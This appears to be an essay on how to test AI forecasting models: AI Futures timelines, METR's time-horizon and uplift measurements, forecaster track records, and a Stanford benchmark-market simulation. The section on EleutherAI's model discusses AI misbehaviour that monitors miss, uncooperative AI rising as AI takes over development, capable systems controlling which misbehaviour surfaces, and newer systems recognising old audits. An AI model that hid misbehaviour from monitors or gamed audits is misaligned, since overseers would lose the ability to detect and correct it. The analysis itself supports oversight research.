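A weather forecaster who gives a 35% chance of rain on a hundred different days can check those forecasts by counting how many days were wet. Someone who simulates a loss of control over AI will see one outcome at most. Suppose we read the 35% of good runs in EleutherAI's ensemble as a probability, and a rival model gives 70%. If the future turns out well, the evidence favours the rival by 70 to 35. Someone who previously thought the two models equally good should then be 67% confident in the rival, which is not decisive. If the future turns out badly, it will be too late to use the evidence, which would favour EleutherAI's model by 65 to 30.

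The conditions attached to forecasts make the models harder to check. EleutherAI assumes that policy stays the same, and the AI Futures Project assumes that development goes as fast as technically feasible. If governments slow AI development, the predicted dates will pass without testing either model.

Quantities that change along the way provide more tests, sometimes sharper ones. As Lifland and colleagues acknowledge, their August 2026 forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. If the 1.7 figure is right, METR's report would have raised the odds of a rival model that gave this a 40% chance, relative to theirs, at least tenfold. But such a test mainly bears on the part of the model that produced the prediction, so a model could predict AI capability perfectly for five years and still have the wrong equation for oversight.

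### What can be measured now

The time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, is one of the most closely studied inputs. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated it to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the same tasks. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, that factor equals about five months of growth, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in these models. An untested possibility is that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

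The measurement is also running out of hard tasks. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, at a 50% success rate. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous leader. Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the prediction had been much too conservative. That is probably right, but the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours, barely an improvement on the previous leader, to 66 hours, far beyond what Cotra had expected by December.

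Even a precise measurement of an AI system's time horizon on test questions may not show how well it does real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons implied by AI systems' test scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. The difference matters for predicting when AI could replace a company's engineers, because their work is messier than test questions. According to Naam, the gap is also growing, so a modeller can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of months.

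The AI Futures Project now prefers to use coding uplift, but estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers disagree widely. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 in an April 2026 survey. Daniel Kokotajlo chose 2. Putting each of these estimates into his simple calculation from August gives:

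| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| 1.04 | spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | spring 2029 |
| 2 | spring 2028 |
| 4 | autumn 2027 |

A better study of how much AI helps engineers today could settle more of the disagreement than another year of work on the equations.

Modellers should check whether the trends they measure hold outside the areas where measurement is easy. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had too little early data to rule it out. A model that applies the faster trend to all cognitive work goes beyond this evidence.

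### How the AI Futures forecasts changed

The AI Futures Project explains its revisions in public, so it is possible to see what caused them. These are the forecasters' median dates for the Automated Coder, after they had adjusted the model's output by judgement:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | about 2030 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | earlier by a similar amount |
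| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In December 2025 the new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one. Most of the delay came from new equations, as the previous section showed. The forecasters then added further delay, about a year and a half for Lifland and one year for Kokotajlo, although Kokotajlo had a strong intuition that full coding automation was less than five years away. Kokotajlo also thought that benchmark progress would probably slow within a year or two, because companies couldn't keep increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at the same pace.

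Progress sped up instead. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier because the data gave a shorter doubling time for the time horizon and because Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for the Automated Coder, which was a matter of judgement.

The August revision added uplift and revenue as alternatives to the time horizon. Kokotajlo guessed the parameters for each method, and all three then gave nearly the same date, which made him more confident. The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because they all feed into the same model and differ only in how they set the requirement for the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that its forecasters may have subconsciously chosen parameters that favoured their existing views. They tried to choose the parameters before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen those of the simple uplift model.

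The November revision depended mostly on METR's report. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and combined the results of many tests into one score. According to 凤凰网, the score of Anthropic's models had been rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since. The new rate is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the questions give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The 1.7 follows from METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, which is added to the original rate of 1.

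Anyone can examine the published curve behind the 1.9, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the 80%, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up their research. If the ratio were 1.5 and AI were responsible for half of the acceleration, the 1.7 would become 1.25, and the model would have much less acceleration to explain.

In August, Kokotajlo expected the Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, and he gave a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected it in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

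Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorses METR's findings but objects to that last step. METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research. People who expect slow progress often accept that it will, but argue that things outside the laboratory, such as the time it takes to collect data in other fields, will then hold AI back. METR's report has no evidence on this, so it gives them no reason to change their minds. The objection is good, but it applies less to the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose work is AI research. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration.

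The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He also asks why forecasters needed METR's report at all, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar progress for months. A forecast that changes this much because of one report probably gave too little weight to earlier evidence.

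A general test is whether forecasters can predict which way their next revision will go. If they can, they haven't yet used everything they know. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold next month, weighted by how likely each one is. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing towards shorter timelines and expected his next revision to go that way. It did, so his published dates had been later than his own evidence suggested.

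Forecasters also need to be careful about what counts as a success. Lifland justified adding delay to the model's output by citing an earlier case in which he had forecast the superhuman coder for 2030, the old model had given December 2028, and he thought 2030 now looked more accurate. He was still making this argument in August 2026. By November he expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027, which makes even the old model's date look late. Nothing had happened in the meantime to settle which date was right, but the later forecast he had used to judge them had changed.

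Some of these forecasts can soon be tested. The old model's central date for the superhuman coder was January 2027 under an accelerating trend. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, so it could fail within a few years. Lifland's 80% range, from June 2027 to October 2070, may accurately describe his uncertainty, but almost any future would be consistent with it.

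### Is reality ahead of *AI 2027* or behind it?

The project has also graded the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast various quantities had moved compared with the scenario. In February they put the overall pace at about 65% of what was predicted, but the figure depended on how they averaged. Grouping the predictions into categories gave 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

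By August, with more data, Lifland and colleagues estimated 70% to 90%. The story's claim that Chinese AI would be about six months behind was close to one analysis, which put the gap at seven months, but its prediction that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026 did not hold up. The biggest error was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI, though the forecasters wonder whether they chose a poor measure of it.

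Three months later, the same forecasters concluded that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the story. The August grade averaged many quantities and the November result concerned only one, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But in August, a closely related quantity, AI's contribution to software research, had been lagging far behind the others. The forecasters had changed their estimate of the present because of METR's report. A prediction can't be graded more precisely than its subject can be measured, and measurements of AI's contribution to research are still very imprecise.

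### Most forecasts were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider range of forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

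| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
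| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on both tests but was still far off. One reason was that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Every modeller who extends a trend has to choose which trend to extend. Todd often cautiously picked a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one, and the faster one continued. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%.

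These misses are not independent. Faster general progress raises scores on every test, so five forecasts that were too slow may mostly reflect one mistake about the pace of progress. The misses also come from a single 18-month period in which progress accelerated. A modeller shouldn't move every date earlier on the assumption that forecasts are always too slow.

Most forecasters did correctly expect little effect on employment and economic output by now. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high. So a modeller who makes capability grow faster because of Todd's results has no reason to speed up the model's economic effects by the same amount.

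### Testing EleutherAI's model

EleutherAI's model makes predictions about misbehaviour that people can check long before anyone loses control of AI. For example, it predicts that newer audits of older AI systems will find more misbehaviour than earlier audits did, because the original monitors missed some of it. EleutherAI found support for this in the reports that Anthropic publishes with its AI systems.

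The result is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for the model. Almost any model in which monitors miss something and then improve would make the same prediction. A newer audit might also find more because it defines misbehaviour more broadly or raises more false alarms. EleutherAI therefore wants the newly found behaviour to be something people broadly agree is undesirable.

Besides confirming the direction, repeated audits could help the modeller estimate what fraction of misbehaviour the original monitors caught. Suppose monitors flagged 2.5% of an AI system's work when it was released, and a later audit of the same system flags 4%. The original monitors then caught at most 2.5 ÷ 4, or about 63%, of the misbehaviour. EleutherAI samples this fraction from 30% to 90%, so a single such audit would rule out nearly half of the range. If further audits found 4.4% and then 4.5%, the total would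 seem to be levelling off, and the modeller could estimate the fraction at about 55%. For now, newer audits keep finding more, so they can only set an upper limit on the fraction. Even if the total levelled off, the estimate would not be conclusive, because auditors might simply have stopped getting better. EleutherAI also considers that a very capable adversary could control which misbehaviour comes to light.

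The other prediction is still untested. EleutherAI expects the trend in uncooperative behaviour to bend upwards as AI takes over AI development from people. On the central path, AI labour overtakes human labour in about a year, so the bend could become visible fairly soon.

Better monitors would also make observed misbehaviour rise, even if AI systems behaved as before. To distinguish better detection from worse behaviour, researchers need to run the same old audit on each new system. EleutherAI recommends preserving old audits for this purpose, along with the settings in which developers used each system. The test would be imperfect, because newer systems may have learned to recognise an old audit. If misbehaviour on the repeated audit stayed flat, that would count against the model's central parameter values, but it wouldn't refute the equations, since about a third of the sampled runs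 end with little uncooperative AI.

### Stress-testing the Stanford simulation

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* has the more modest aim of generating hypotheses for other researchers to test, and its modellers don't claim to predict the real market. They tested whether the simulation is a reasonable setting for experiments, and whether their main finding, about private benchmarks, holds up inside it.

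The main finding, that private benchmarks bring scores closer to customers' satisfaction in most cases but not all, held across different seeds and mostly held when fixed rules replaced the language models. The more specific claim that private tests are worse for clinical and legal reasoning was less robust, since it disappeared in the fixed-rule version when one more benchmark was added. The regulator's effect on market concentration was inconsistent, so the simulation supports no conclusion about it.

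The two versions agree partly because they share the formulas for scores and satisfaction, and because fixed rules in both determine how companies revise their beliefs about the benchmarks. Nearly all of the effect in the fixed-rule version came from scoring the same AI models with different weights, and those weights don't change with the seed. The tests are therefore good evidence that the finding follows from the modellers' assumptions, but more runs can't show whether real private benchmarks shift the weights in the same way.

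Simulations with language models are especially hard to validate. Larooij and Törnberg, whose argument the Stanford team discusses, give three reasons. Language models are black boxes, so nobody can trace a decision back to a rule. They have cultural biases, which a simulated population may inherit. They also give different answers to the same question, so a modeller can't easily tell a real effect from noise. The audit of language models playing the AI race adds a fourth reason, which is that a model can make a sensible-looking move without understanding the game.

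The Stanford team uses language models only for the decisions of companies, funders and the regulator. Fixed rules govern everything else, including customers, test scores and incidents, so a reader can trace exactly what happens after a strange decision, even if the decision itself remains unexplained. The fixed-rule version can run many more times, which makes it better for statistics, while the language models' written reasoning lets the modellers examine why an actor did something.

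This prevents a language model from inventing an unrealistic market, but the language model still makes the decisions that are hardest to check against real companies. Its written reasoning may also not be the true cause of its choices. A more direct check would be to give the language model the information that a real company had before a known decision and see whether it makes the same choice. The modeller would have to use decisions not described in the language model's training data.

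### Reporting a model so that others can check it

Readers can check a model only if they have the code that produced the results, including any numbers the modellers entered by hand. Modellers should also publish the random seeds, so that others can reproduce individual runs, and state the exact version of any language model they used. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* publishes its code and gives the seed and language model (Claude Opus 4.6) for the run it presents in detail. An interactive version, like EleutherAI's, also helps because people can try their own assumptions without programming.

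Modellers should report each parameter's range and central value, whether these come from data or judgement, and whether they had seen the model's results when they chose them. The AI Futures Project disclosed this last point for Lifland's uplift parameters. If some evidence has to stay secret, modellers should at least tell readers which conclusions depend on it. METR's report on Anthropic has a table listing the internal material METR received and what it could publish.

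Failed checks are at least as informative as successful ones. Lifland and colleagues reported how unlikely METR's result had been under their model, and said they couldn't fully explain why the model had given it such a low probability. Without that admission, their new dates would have looked like a routine update. Modellers should also report any variations they tried that made a finding disappear, as the Stanford team did with the extra benchmark.

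Predictions need a date, a probability and a source that will settle them, and the modeller should write down in advance what would change the forecast. In December 2025, Kokotajlo said he would take it as evidence for shorter timelines if AI companies' revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and as evidence for longer ones if it only doubled. The project's figure at the time was about $20 billion. By September 2026, Todd reports, Anthropic alone was earning around $65 billion a year.
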